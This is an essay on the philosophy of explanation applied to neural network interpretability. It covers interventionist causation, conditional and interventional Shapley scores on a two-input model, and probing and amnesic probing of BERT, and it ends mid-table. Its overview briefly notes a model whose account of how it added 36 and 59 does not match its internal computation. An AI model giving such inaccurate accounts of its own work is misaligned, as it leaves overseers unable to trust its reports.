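# Whether explaining why a model gives an output requires substantive causal or truth-making claims

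## What is asked when someone asks why a model gave an output

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates in steps called layers. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what such networks do, and much of its work addresses why a model returned a particular output for a particular input. The answers usually contain the word "because". For example, a model labelled a film review negative because of the word "dull", or it completed a sentence correctly because one of its components copied a name. Philosophers of science disagree about what someone who gives such an answer is committed to. Some think that the person is claiming a cause, and that the claim is incomplete without an account of what causes are. Others think that the person is committed to much less.

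### A function that researchers can take apart

A network starts from a list of numbers that encodes the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights (constants fixed by training), adds up the products and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The resulting numbers are called activations. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's activations, and the last layer returns the output. The output may be a class such as "cat" or, in a language model, a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A standard formula turns these scores, called logits, into a probability distribution.

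All of these numbers are in a computer's memory, so a researcher can stop the run at any layer, read an activation, replace it with a different number and let the remaining layers run. Neuroscientists can do this to a brain only crudely, and meteorologists can hardly do it to the weather at all. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats explainable AI as a causal subject, even describes the study of a network's internals as "exact causal discovery" on the computation graph, the diagram of which numbers feed into which. The hard part is describing millions or billions of numbers briefly and accurately.

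### Why this output and not that one

An accurate description can fail to explain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species accurately without explaining why it develops or behaves as it does. Similarly, a printout of every activation in a network would not tell most people who asked about an output why the model gave it.

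People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, but they often do not state the alternative. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) gives an example from a reading test. Someone writes to Ann that they will meet her at the train station, and a model has to choose whether Ann will come by bus, by car, on foot or by train. It chooses "by train". If the alternative is "on foot", the mention of the station is a good answer. If the writer had also mentioned that Ann lives two hundred miles away, the distance would explain why the model did not choose "on foot", but not why it did not choose "by bus".

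The contrast has an exact definition for simple classifiers. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) considers a model that predicts either "reads" or "skips" from four two-valued features, one of which is length. For one input whose length is "short", the model predicts "reads". If the length changes to "long" and the other three features stay the same, the prediction becomes "skips", so length alone explains why the model predicts "reads" and not "skips". More generally, a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of the input's feature values such that the remaining values do not guarantee the prediction.

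A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so someone who asks why it predicted one of them has to pick an alternative to compare it with. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) calls the predicted token the target and the alternative the foil. One of its methods erases a word from the input and measures how the model's preference for the target over the foil changes. Since erasure becomes impractical with long inputs and many foils, the paper also uses gradients, which measure how sensitive that preference is to small changes in each word. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) scores each input token by how much it adds to the target's logit minus the foil's. A token that raises both logits by the same amount scores zero, even if it raises each of them a lot.

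### The barometer

A barometer falls before a storm but does not cause it. Low air pressure causes both the fall and the storm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists this among the cases that any theory of explanation should get right. The falling barometer lets people predict the storm but is not part of its explanation.

A correlation report states only that two quantities vary together over some set of inputs or occasions. For example, "Storms are more frequent after the barometer needle drops" is true and useful, but it leaves open what would happen if someone moved the needle by hand.

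Moving the barometer's needle by hand is an intervention. In a network, an intervention sets an input or activation to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the idea precise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. Pearl writes a system as a list of equations, one per variable. An intervention on X, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the others unchanged. Let X be the needle's position and Y the storm. P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y), because a low reading is evidence of low pressure. But P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y), because the position of a needle that somebody has moved is not evidence about the pressure.

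Some interventions on X don't show whether X causes Y. An experimenter who looked up the air pressure and set the barometer needle to match would reproduce the correlation between the needle and the weather, even though the needle has no influence on the weather. An ineffective drug can seem to work because taking something makes patients feel better. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock therefore require that the intervention alone fix the value of X, that it affect Y only through X, that it share no causes with Y by another route, and that it leave Y's other causes unchanged. Overwriting an activation meets these conditions about as well as any procedure in science, since the program computes the later numbers from the new value and changes nothing else.

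An interventional claim states what the output is, or would be, under a stated intervention. Push the needle down and the chance of a storm stays the same; lower the air pressure and it goes up. This is the thin sense of a causal claim, and it already goes beyond correlation, as a pair of equations from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes plain. Let

Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V,

where U and V stand for influences that the equations leave out. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The system with the substituted equation has exactly the same solutions as the original, so no record of X, Y and Z can favour one over the other. Yet if an intervention raises Y by one unit, Z rises by c in the original system and does not move in the other.

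A substantive causal claim is an interventional claim plus a thesis about what causation is. Someone might add that low pressure produces the storm through a continuous physical process, that air has a power to behave this way, or that a law of nature connects the pressure and the storm. *Metaphysics of Causation*, a short book in a Cambridge series, reviews six families of theories and finds that none gives a complete reductive analysis, which would define causation in non-causal terms.

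The choice between theories sometimes changes the verdict. A gardener fails to water a plant and the plant dies. Watering would have saved it, so on the interventional account the gardener's failure is a cause. A theory on which causes must transfer energy or some other conserved quantity to their effects has to deny this, because nothing passed from the gardener to the plant. Networks contain something similar. An activation that stays at zero adds nothing to the sums in the next layer, yet the output might have been different had it been larger. (A defender of the transfer theory could reply that a chip storing a zero still has electric charge in it, and that the physical story is therefore complete.)

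A truthmaker is something in the world whose existence makes a statement true. The needle's falling is a truthmaker for "the needle fell". It is harder to find one for "if somebody had held the needle up, the storm would have come anyway", because nobody held the needle up. Philosophers have proposed laws of nature, the powers of things and other possible worlds as truthmakers for such statements.

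Deflationists try to do without such proposals. They explain how people use a word such as "true", "because" or "represents" without positing a substantive property or relation behind it. A deflationist about "because" might say that whoever accepts that the storm came because the pressure fell expects changes in the pressure, but not in the needle, to make a difference to storms. Deflationists think that a full description of this practice leaves nothing more to describe.

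### Three questions in one

The question of whether explanations of outputs need substantive causal or truth-making claims combines at least three questions, which can have different answers.

Carl Hempel, the most influential mid-twentieth-century writer on explanation, thought that an explanation need not have causal content. For him, an explanation shows that an event was to be expected by deriving it from laws of nature and particular circumstances, and only some of those laws are causal. The barometer is a problem for this view because the reliable regularity between needles and storms also tells people what to expect, yet the needle's movement doesn't explain the storm. Many later philosophers concluded that explanations cite causes, but they disagree about whether all explanations do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*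 (2023), Michael Strevens and many defenders of mechanistic explanation hold that every explanation of why or how something happens is causal, at least in an extended sense. Interventionists can allow that some of these explanations are not causal.

An explanation with causal content may not need a theory of what causation is. Strevens designs his account to work without one. He takes the notion of causal influence from fundamental physics, lets any of several philosophical theories fill it in, and then works out which influences belong in an explanation. Philosophers who write about mechanisms also work without an agreed theory of causation. Carl Craver borrows from Woodward's interventionism, Stuart Glennan defines causation in terms of mechanisms, and a well-known 2000 paper by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver gives up on a general theory in favour of particular verbs such as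 "push" and "attract". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives this disagreement more weight, saying that a person's view of causation hugely influences what they will accept as a mechanism. The gardener example suggests that both sides are partly right. Most theories agree about air pressure and storms, so someone explaining a storm can leave the choice between them open, but someone explaining a death by neglect may not be able to.

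A further question is whether the explanation needs a truthmaker. In *Interventionism and the Missing Metaphysics*, Woodward (2014) replies to philosophers who fault his theory for not supplying truthmakers for causal and explanatory claims. His position is the clearest example of holding that explanations make causal claims without holding that they need truthmakers. In *Methodology, Ontology, and Interventionism*, Woodward (2014) defends interventionism as a contribution to method, not as a set of theses about the metaphysics of causation.

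Someone can make a causal claim without taking a position on what makes it true. When a forecaster says that a storm came because the pressure fell, she means that the weather would have been different if the pressure had been different, and that moving the barometer's needle would have changed nothing. This is a causal claim, but she has not said whether causation is a matter of laws, powers or processes, or what in the world makes her claim about what would have happened true. She would run the same experiments whichever view she held. The opposite combination is also possible. A philosopher who believes that numbers exist can say that a mathematical explanation has truthmakers but cites no causes.

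An obvious objection to the thin position is that the conditions on an intervention use the word "cause" throughout, so an interventional claim still relies on causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that nobody can use interventions to reduce causal claims to non-causal ones, but denies that this makes the account empty. To find out whether X causes Y, an experimenter needs causal knowledge about how the intervention works, but need not already know whether X causes Y. The account also has different implications from its rivals in cases like the gardener's, which an empty account could not have. An interventional claim is therefore still causal, but it is thin in the sense that it carries no further thesis about what causation consists in. For a network, even the causal knowledge it presupposes is modest, since the program fixes which numbers feed into which.

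A stronger objection is that the forecaster's statement may have a truthmaker even if she need not mention one. The dispute over whether an unmentioned truthmaker matters to the explanation belongs with the case of Dallas, Texas and Austin.

### Why interpretability researchers have a stake in this

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside trained networks for the parts and interactions responsible for the networks' behavior, and they have adopted the causal vocabulary of the philosophy of mechanisms. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense, which show how regularities arise from causal structure. The usual tools suit that aim. Researchers remove a component's contribution (ablation), replace an activation with one from another run (activation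 patching) or push activations in a chosen direction (steering), and then look at the output.

*Mechanistic?* (2024) traces the word "mechanistic" in the field's name to causal mechanisms, which are functions that turn some variables of a causal model into others. It notes that some researchers reserve the word for explanations that follow the whole path from input to output. Such an explanation requires more than identifying a cause. A randomised trial can show that a drug brings about recovery without showing how. Similarly, a researcher who erases an input word and sees the output change learns that the word affects the output without learning how it does so.

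Some of the terms borrowed from philosophy imply more than the experiments require. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) first describes mechanisms as entities and activities "responsible for producing" a phenomenon, then turns to interventionism, the view that causal relations are a matter of what would change under manipulation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires the field's explanations to be "ontic", which the philosopher Wesley Salmon used for the view that explanations are things or structures in the world. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) requires less. On its account, explaining why something is so means finding what makes a difference to it and answering questions about what would happen if things were otherwise. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also refers to difference-making,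 and warns against "just-so" stories with no connection to a model's internal workings.

Ablation and patching can show that a plausible explanation is false, because they directly test claims about how the output would change if a component were altered. They do not test whether a component produces the output in some sense beyond making a difference to it. A researcher who believes that it does needs an argument that does not rest on these experiments alone.

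These distinctions apply to eight cases. One model uses only one of its two inputs, but some explanation methods also credit the other. In the language model BERT, activations can carry grammatical information that the model does not use, and Pearl's ladder from seeing to doing helps describe the difference between carrying information and using it. A network trained on the board game Othello raises the question of what "it represents the board" adds to a list of interventions and their results. GPT-2 has backup components for working out who received what in a sentence, so removing a cause may barely change the output. A proof about one small network's behaviour may explain that behaviour without citing causes. A production language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas reaches "Austin" through an intermediate step for "Texas", which raises the question of what makes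 that explanation true. When asked how it added 36 and 59, a model gives an account that does not match the computation researchers found inside it. Several different explanations fit small networks that compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

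## Credit for an input the model ignores

Suppose a model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each either 0 or 1. It returns X₁ and ignores X₂, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, each input is 1 half of the time, and the two inputs agree 90% of the time, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) each make up 45% of the data, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each make up 5%. When the input is (1, 1), the model returns 1. Anyone who reads the formula can see that it does so because X₁ is 1, but one common way of dividing the credit for this output gives two fifths of it to X₂.

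Feature attribution methods score each input by how much it contributed to an output. Many of them use Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be what a set of members S would earn without the others. The members join one at a time, and each gets the amount by which the earnings rise when he or she joins. This amount depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value of member i is the average over every possible order of joining:

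φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of members, the sum runs over all n! orders, and S is the set of members who join before i. The values always add up to the earnings of the whole group minus those of the empty group.

For a model, the members are the inputs, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The model can't run with an input missing, so the researcher has to fill in the unknown inputs with values from the data and average the results.

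### Two ways to fill in a missing input

The conditional method takes the missing values from cases in the data that match the known inputs. The interventional method sets the known inputs directly and takes the missing values from all cases in the data.

If neither input is known, the average output is 0.5 under both methods, because X₁ is 1 half of the time. If X₁ = 1 is known, the output is 1 whatever X₂ is. The methods differ only when X₂ = 1 is known and X₁ is missing. The conditional method then averages only over the cases where X₂ is 1, which are 50% of the data. Both inputs are 1 in 45% of the data, so the average output is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The interventional method takes X₁ from all of the data, so the average output stays at 0.5.

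| Known inputs | v, conditional | v, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two inputs can join in two orders. On the conditional method:

- If X₁ joins before X₂, then X₁ adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and X₂ adds 1 − 1 = 0.
- If X₂ joins before X₁, then X₂ adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and X₁ adds 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

The averages are φ₁ = (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 and φ₂ = (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2. On the interventional method:

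- If X₁ joins before X₂, then X₁ adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and X₂ adds 1 − 1 = 0.
- If X₂ joins before X₁, then X₂ adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and X₁ adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The averages are now φ₁ = 0.5 and φ₂ = 0. Both pairs of scores add up to 0.5, which is the difference between the model's output of 1 and its average output.

For any rate of agreement r, the same steps give X₂ a conditional score of (r − 0.5)/2. The score is 0 if the inputs are unrelated, 0.25 if they always agree and −0.2 if they agree only 10% of the time. The model is the same function throughout, so these changes come only from the data. The interventional score is 0 at every rate.

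### The dispute over which answer is right

The case in which the inputs always agree comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), who think the conditional method is a mistake. They criticize the theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values. Its developers, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, defined its scores by the conditional method but approximated them with the interventional one, which is much easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional method already gave the right quantity.

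Shapley's method guarantees that a member who never adds anything gets nothing, so it is puzzling that the conditional score can credit an input the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to the value function v, not to the model f. X₂ never changes the model's output for a complete input, but learning X₂ does change the average output expected by someone who doesn't yet know X₁.

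Their main argument is causal. They distinguish the real features of a person or thing from the numbers entered into the program. In a model that predicts a disease from symptoms, the disease causes the symptoms, but the numbers entered for the symptoms cause the prediction. A researcher can change one of these numbers without changing the patient. To compute what would happen to the output, she needs to know only that the inputs cause it, not how the real features affect one another.

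They also tested both methods on linear models, which multiply each input by a constant and add up the results. They took an input's true contribution to be its constant times the input's distance from its average. The interventional scores came closer to this standard on simulated data with three and ten inputs and on smartphone recordings of human activity. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the standard is itself the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. A defender of the conditional method would reject that standard, so the tests show only that the two methods give different answers, which the two-input example had already shown.

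The usual objection to the interventional method is that it runs the model on unrealistic inputs. When X₂ = 1 is known, it gives the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 1) equal weight, although (0, 1) is only 5% of the data. If the inputs always agreed, half of the average would come from a pair that never occurs. This does no harm when the model is a known formula, but a trained network may return almost anything for inputs unlike those in its training data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland made this objection for risk management, arguing that the interventional method gives implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, similarly warn that overwriting a network's activations directly may create combinations that no input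 could produce, so they change a compressed version of the activations instead.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also mentions a compromise that computes the interventional quantity but fills in missing inputs only in realistic ways. If the two inputs always agreed, the only realistic way to complete X₂ = 1 would be (1, 1), so the ignored input would get credit again. The objection shows that an interventional score depends on which replacement values the researcher chooses, and that she should therefore report them, but it doesn't show that X₂ affects the output.

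In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek, and SHAP's creators, Lundberg and Lee, think neither method is right in general. They trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, using survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional method gave body mass index no credit, while the conditional method gave it some because it is correlated with inputs the model did use. Such a score can be useful. For example, if a company has removed race from a model's inputs, a conditional score for race may reveal that the remaining inputs act as a substitute for it.

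Chen and colleagues compared the methods on two practical problems. One was a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This is expected, because replacing an input is an intervention, and a correlated input that the model ignores can't change the prediction. An applicant who wants to know which inputs raised her predicted risk needs this kind of score. It may still be a poor guide to what she should do, because taking a better-paid job may change several of her other features too. Predicting the result would require causal knowledge of the world outside the model.

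The other problem was to find the genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking, because it spread credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. But the interventional method did about as well with an Elastic Net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Someone with a question about the data may therefore need a different model as much as a different score. Neither ranking establishes that a gene affects the response, but either one gives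 biologists a list of genes to test.

Chen and colleagues conclude that interventional scores are true to the model, that conditional scores are true to the data, and that most uses of explainable AI call for interventional scores. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) disagrees in part, claiming that conditional scores are true to both. It recommends interventional scores for a court and conditional scores for a hospital, presumably because a court wants to know what a decision was based on and a doctor wants to know what a patient's measurements indicate. It also splits the conditional score into a direct, interventional part and an indirect part that comes from the other inputs. In the two-input example, X₂'s score of 0.2 is entirely indirect.

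Conditional scores depend partly on the model. If a second model returned X₂ and ignored X₁, its conditional scores for (1, 1) would be 0.2 and 0.3 instead of 0.3 and 0.2. But if the inputs were always equal, both models would get 0.25 and 0.25, even though one uses only X₁ and the other only X₂. The interventional scores would still be 0.5 and 0 for one model and 0 and 0.5 for the other. Scores that are the same for both models are not true to the model in the sense that matters to someone asking which input it used.

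Researchers still disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional scores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice a source of controversy and computes both versions for prediction tasks based on US census data. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together "needs causal context". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the two scores as answers to different questions. The interventional score measures how the prediction would change if somebody set an input to another value, and the conditional score measures how the expected prediction changes when somebody learns the input's value. On this reading, much of the dispute comes from using the word "importance" for both answers.

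### Salmon's statistical relevance

Conditional scores resemble a theory of explanation several decades older. Wesley Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, rejected Hempel's view that an explanation shows an event was to be expected. Suppose a man takes vitamin C for a cold and recovers within a week. His recovery was to be expected, because almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C. But almost all colds clear up within a week without it too, so the vitamin doesn't explain his recovery.

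For Salmon, what the vitamin lacks is statistical relevance. A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B in a population A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

An explanation starts with the probability of the outcome in the whole population. It then divides the population into groups with different probabilities and gives the group the case belongs to. The groups must be what Salmon called homogeneous, meaning that no further factor changes the probability within any of them.

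The outcome need not be probable. Paresis, a form of brain damage, occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, and only a small percentage of them develop it. Hempel's account has trouble with this case because even someone who knew a patient had untreated syphilis would not have expected paresis. Salmon could say that the syphilis explains the paresis because it raises the probability of paresis from zero to a small positive number.

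X₂ meets the definition of statistical relevance to the model's output, because the probability that the output is 1 is 0.5 over all the data and 0.9 over the cases where X₂ is 1. X₂ adds this difference of 0.4 in the conditional calculation when it joins before X₁, and its score of 0.2 is half of that difference.

Salmon's full account nevertheless gives X₂ no explanatory role. Once the data are divided into cases with X₁ = 1 and X₁ = 0, the output is certain in each group and X₂ changes nothing. In the term Salmon took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, X₁ "screens off" X₂ from the output, and Salmon's account gives screened-off factors no explanatory value. The Shapley formula still gives X₂ credit because it also counts the order in which X₂ joins before X₁.

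Salmon used screening off to deal with common causes, such as the air pressure that affects both the barometer and the storm. On days when the pressure falls, the barometer reading makes no difference to the probability of a storm. He concluded that he could handle such cases without a separate concept of cause.

But screening off also occurs where there is no common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that A, B and C have the same relations of statistical relevance whether B causes both A and C, or A causes B and B causes C. B screens off A from C in both structures, but A causes C only in the second, which is a chain. Networks contain many such chains. Suppose that a model labels a film review negative because of the word "dull". All the activations in a middle layer together determine the output, so they screen off the word. Salmon's rule would then deny the word any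 explanatory value, even though deleting it would have changed the label.

Statistics can also fail to show which input the model reads. If X₁ and X₂ always agree, each predicts the output perfectly and neither screens off the other, however much data we collect. A researcher could find out by running the model once on (1, 0), where it outputs 1 if it reads X₁ and 0 if it reads X₂. With 90% agreement, the data already include cases where the inputs differ, which is why Salmon's account gets that version right.

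Salmon later gave up trying to define explanation or causation in purely statistical terms, especially in a 1984 book. He turned instead to a substantive theory of causation based on physical processes that can carry a mark from one place to another, as a baseball carries a scuff. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this theory still relied on claims about what would happen, since an unmarked process counts as causal if it would carry a mark. Salmon later tried to remove this reliance. For the two-input model, the claims about what would happen are enough, and the physical theory would not change the scores.

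### What statistical relevance can explain about deep learning

Tim Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, argues that Salmon's account is still useful for understanding neural networks. He proves that Salmon's homogeneous groups are equivalent to a minimal sufficient statistic, which is the shortest summary of data that keeps all the information about a quantity of interest. For example, to estimate how biased a coin is from a hundred independent tosses, a statistician needs the number of heads but not their order. Similarly, Salmon's method puts two cases in the same group when the outcome is equally probable in both, and ignores all other differences between them.

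Räz connects this result to deep learning through the information bottleneck, a theory on which networks learn to summarise their inputs. Let X be the input, Y the correct label and T the summary. The theory looks for a T that minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where I measures how much information two quantities share and β sets how much weight to give to predicting the label. A good summary of a photograph would keep what helps to tell cats from dogs and drop the colour of the sofa. Researchers dispute how closely trained networks follow this theory, and Räz's link to deep learning depends on it. His mathematical result does not.

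The resulting explanations are about which differences between inputs matter for predicting a label. They can help explain why a network can discard most of the detail in a photograph and still classify it correctly. Harradon and colleagues claim that explanations of a network's decisions "must be" causal models, because someone who requests an explanation is asking which changes to the input would change the output. That is reasonable for a question about a particular decision, but it would be too strong as a claim about everything people want explained about networks. Räz calls his own notion of explanation "subcausal".

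Statistical relevance doesn't necessarily explain why a particular model gave a particular output. Suppose the correct label in the two-input example always equals X₁, and the two inputs always agree. Grouping the data by X₁ then gives the same groups as grouping them by X₂. Both groupings predict the label perfectly, so either one works for someone studying the prediction task, but neither shows which input the model uses.

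In the later *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) suggests that explanations can contrast models or data as well as inputs. This fits the two-input case well. If someone asks why X₂ has a conditional score of 0.2 here but 0 in another dataset, the answer is that the inputs are correlated here but unrelated in the other dataset. The question is about correlation, so an interventional claim about the model would be irrelevant.

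Explaining why this model returned 1 for (1, 1) requires saying what it would have returned for other inputs. It returns 0 for (0, 1) and still returns 1 for (1, 0), so X₁ made the difference and X₂ did not. Like the forecaster's claim about the storm, this explanation needs no theory of what causation is.

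## Grammar in BERT: information present and information used

The formula of the two-input model shows which input it uses. A trained language model has no formula that anyone could read in this way, so researchers began by looking for information in its activations. Many studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in hidden words. For every word in a sentence, each layer of BERT computes a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version) that depends on both the word and the words around it.

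English speakers know that words like "a" or "the" could fill the gap in "She gave him ... book" and that words like "sleep" could not. The gap needs a determiner, which is a part of speech, like nouns and verbs. BERT completes such sentences well, and researchers wanted to know whether it uses parts of speech to do so.

### Probes and random labels

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a word's activations h, computes Ah + b to get one score for each part of speech, and picks the part of speech with the highest score. Researchers adjust A and b using hand-labelled sentences, leaving BERT unchanged, and then test the probe on other sentences. In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a linear probe on BERT's last layer labelled 92.34% of words correctly, choosing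 from twelve parts of speech. Always guessing the most common one would have been right for 31.76% of words.

This result is only a correlation, so it does not show that BERT uses parts of speech. The two-input model ignores X₂, but its output matches X₂ 90% of the time, so a probe could recover X₂ from the output with 90% accuracy.

A more basic problem with probes is that a powerful classifier can learn almost anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters, using a slightly older language model, ELMo. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 finer-grained parts of speech. If "dog" got label 17, it had label 17 in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang called this a control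 task and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real part-of-speech labels and 71.2% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Reducing the extra layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points. In a second task, the probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the verb that a subject belongs to. The 1,000-unit probe did slightly better on random rules (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%).

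Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to encode more grammar. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because it makes the word easier to identify.

Other researchers agreed that probes need a baseline but criticised this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in a control task it always has the same label. The ideal probe for a control task therefore only memorises, so the task is quite unlike the linguistic task it controls for. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48% of random labels right, although the paper's other tests suggested that this probe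 learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. That doubt seems right, because a probe can look up a word's label only if the activations identify the word.

Researchers still use control tasks, often in modified form. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a written chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. As a control, the paper also trains probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes, on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, beat this control.

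According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. Even if the representation encodes the property, the rest of the model may not use that information.

### Erasing parts of speech

Elazar and colleagues proposed to find out whether BERT uses a property by removing it and seeing whether BERT gets worse at predicting words. They called the method amnesic probing. If a linear probe detects the property along a direction w in the space of activations, the following formula removes that direction from the activations h:

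h′ = h − ((w · h)/(w · w)) w.

Now w · h′ = 0, so this probe can no longer tell words apart. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researchers train one, remove its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

They applied it to BERT's last layer for six properties: two versions of part of speech (with 12 and 45 classes), the type of grammatical dependency between words, the labels of named entities such as people and places, and the beginnings and ends of phrases. In the first experiments, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it mostly had to reproduce that word. It was right about 94% of the time before any removal. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

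| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency type | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Phrase beginnings | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
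| Phrase ends | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe can find the ends of phrases with 83% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. When this information was removed, BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose slightly, from 94.00% to 94.32%. The information was therefore present in the last layer but did not help BERT predict words from there. Probes detected dependency types less accurately than phrase ends, but removing information about dependency types ruined the predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy and the effect of removal were almost uncorrelated. Six properties are too few to establish how the two are generally related, but the result for phrase ends is enough to show that a model does not necessarily use information that a probe can find.

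The last column shows the effect of removing random directions, since any large change to the activations may hurt BERT's performance. Removing 264 random directions lowered accuracy by about 4 points, while removing the directions for the 12 parts of speech lowered it by 32. The comparison is much less convincing for dependency types, because removing 738 directions out of 768 dimensions left so little information that BERT did badly whichever directions were removed.

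They also gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and retrained its last step. With the 12 parts of speech restored, accuracy rose to 97.26%, higher than before the removal, because the labels also supplied information the model previously had to infer. With dependency types restored, accuracy rose to only 73.78%, so the removal had evidently destroyed other information too.

BERT's usual task is to predict a hidden word. It was right 56.98% of the time, and removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered this to 33.28%. Accuracy on conjunctions such as "and" fell from 78.01% to 4.28% and on determiners from 82.29% to 16.64%, but on nouns it fell only from 42.91% to 34.26%. Where the right word was "and", "of" or "a", the altered model sometimes predicted "rotate", "say" or "final". This pattern makes sense if BERT uses parts of speech to determine whether a gap needs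 a grammatical word. For dependency types, targeted and random removal both lowered accuracy to 4.67%, which by the researchers' rule provides no evidence that BERT uses them.

Whether BERT uses a property also depends on the layer. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases begin did the most harm in the fifth and seventh layers, and removing information about where they end did the most harm in the sixth. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and retain them unused in its final layers.

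### Erasing less

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the experiment and compared INLP with two gentler methods. For each class, mean projection removes only the direction from the average activation of all other classes to the average activation of that class. For 12 parts of speech it removes 12 directions, whereas INLP removed 240 in the repeated experiment. LEACE provably removes all the information that a linear classifier could use. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly after each kind of removal. The intact model again scored 94.12%.

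| Property | INLP | Random, same size | Mean projection | Random, same size | LEACE | Random, same size |
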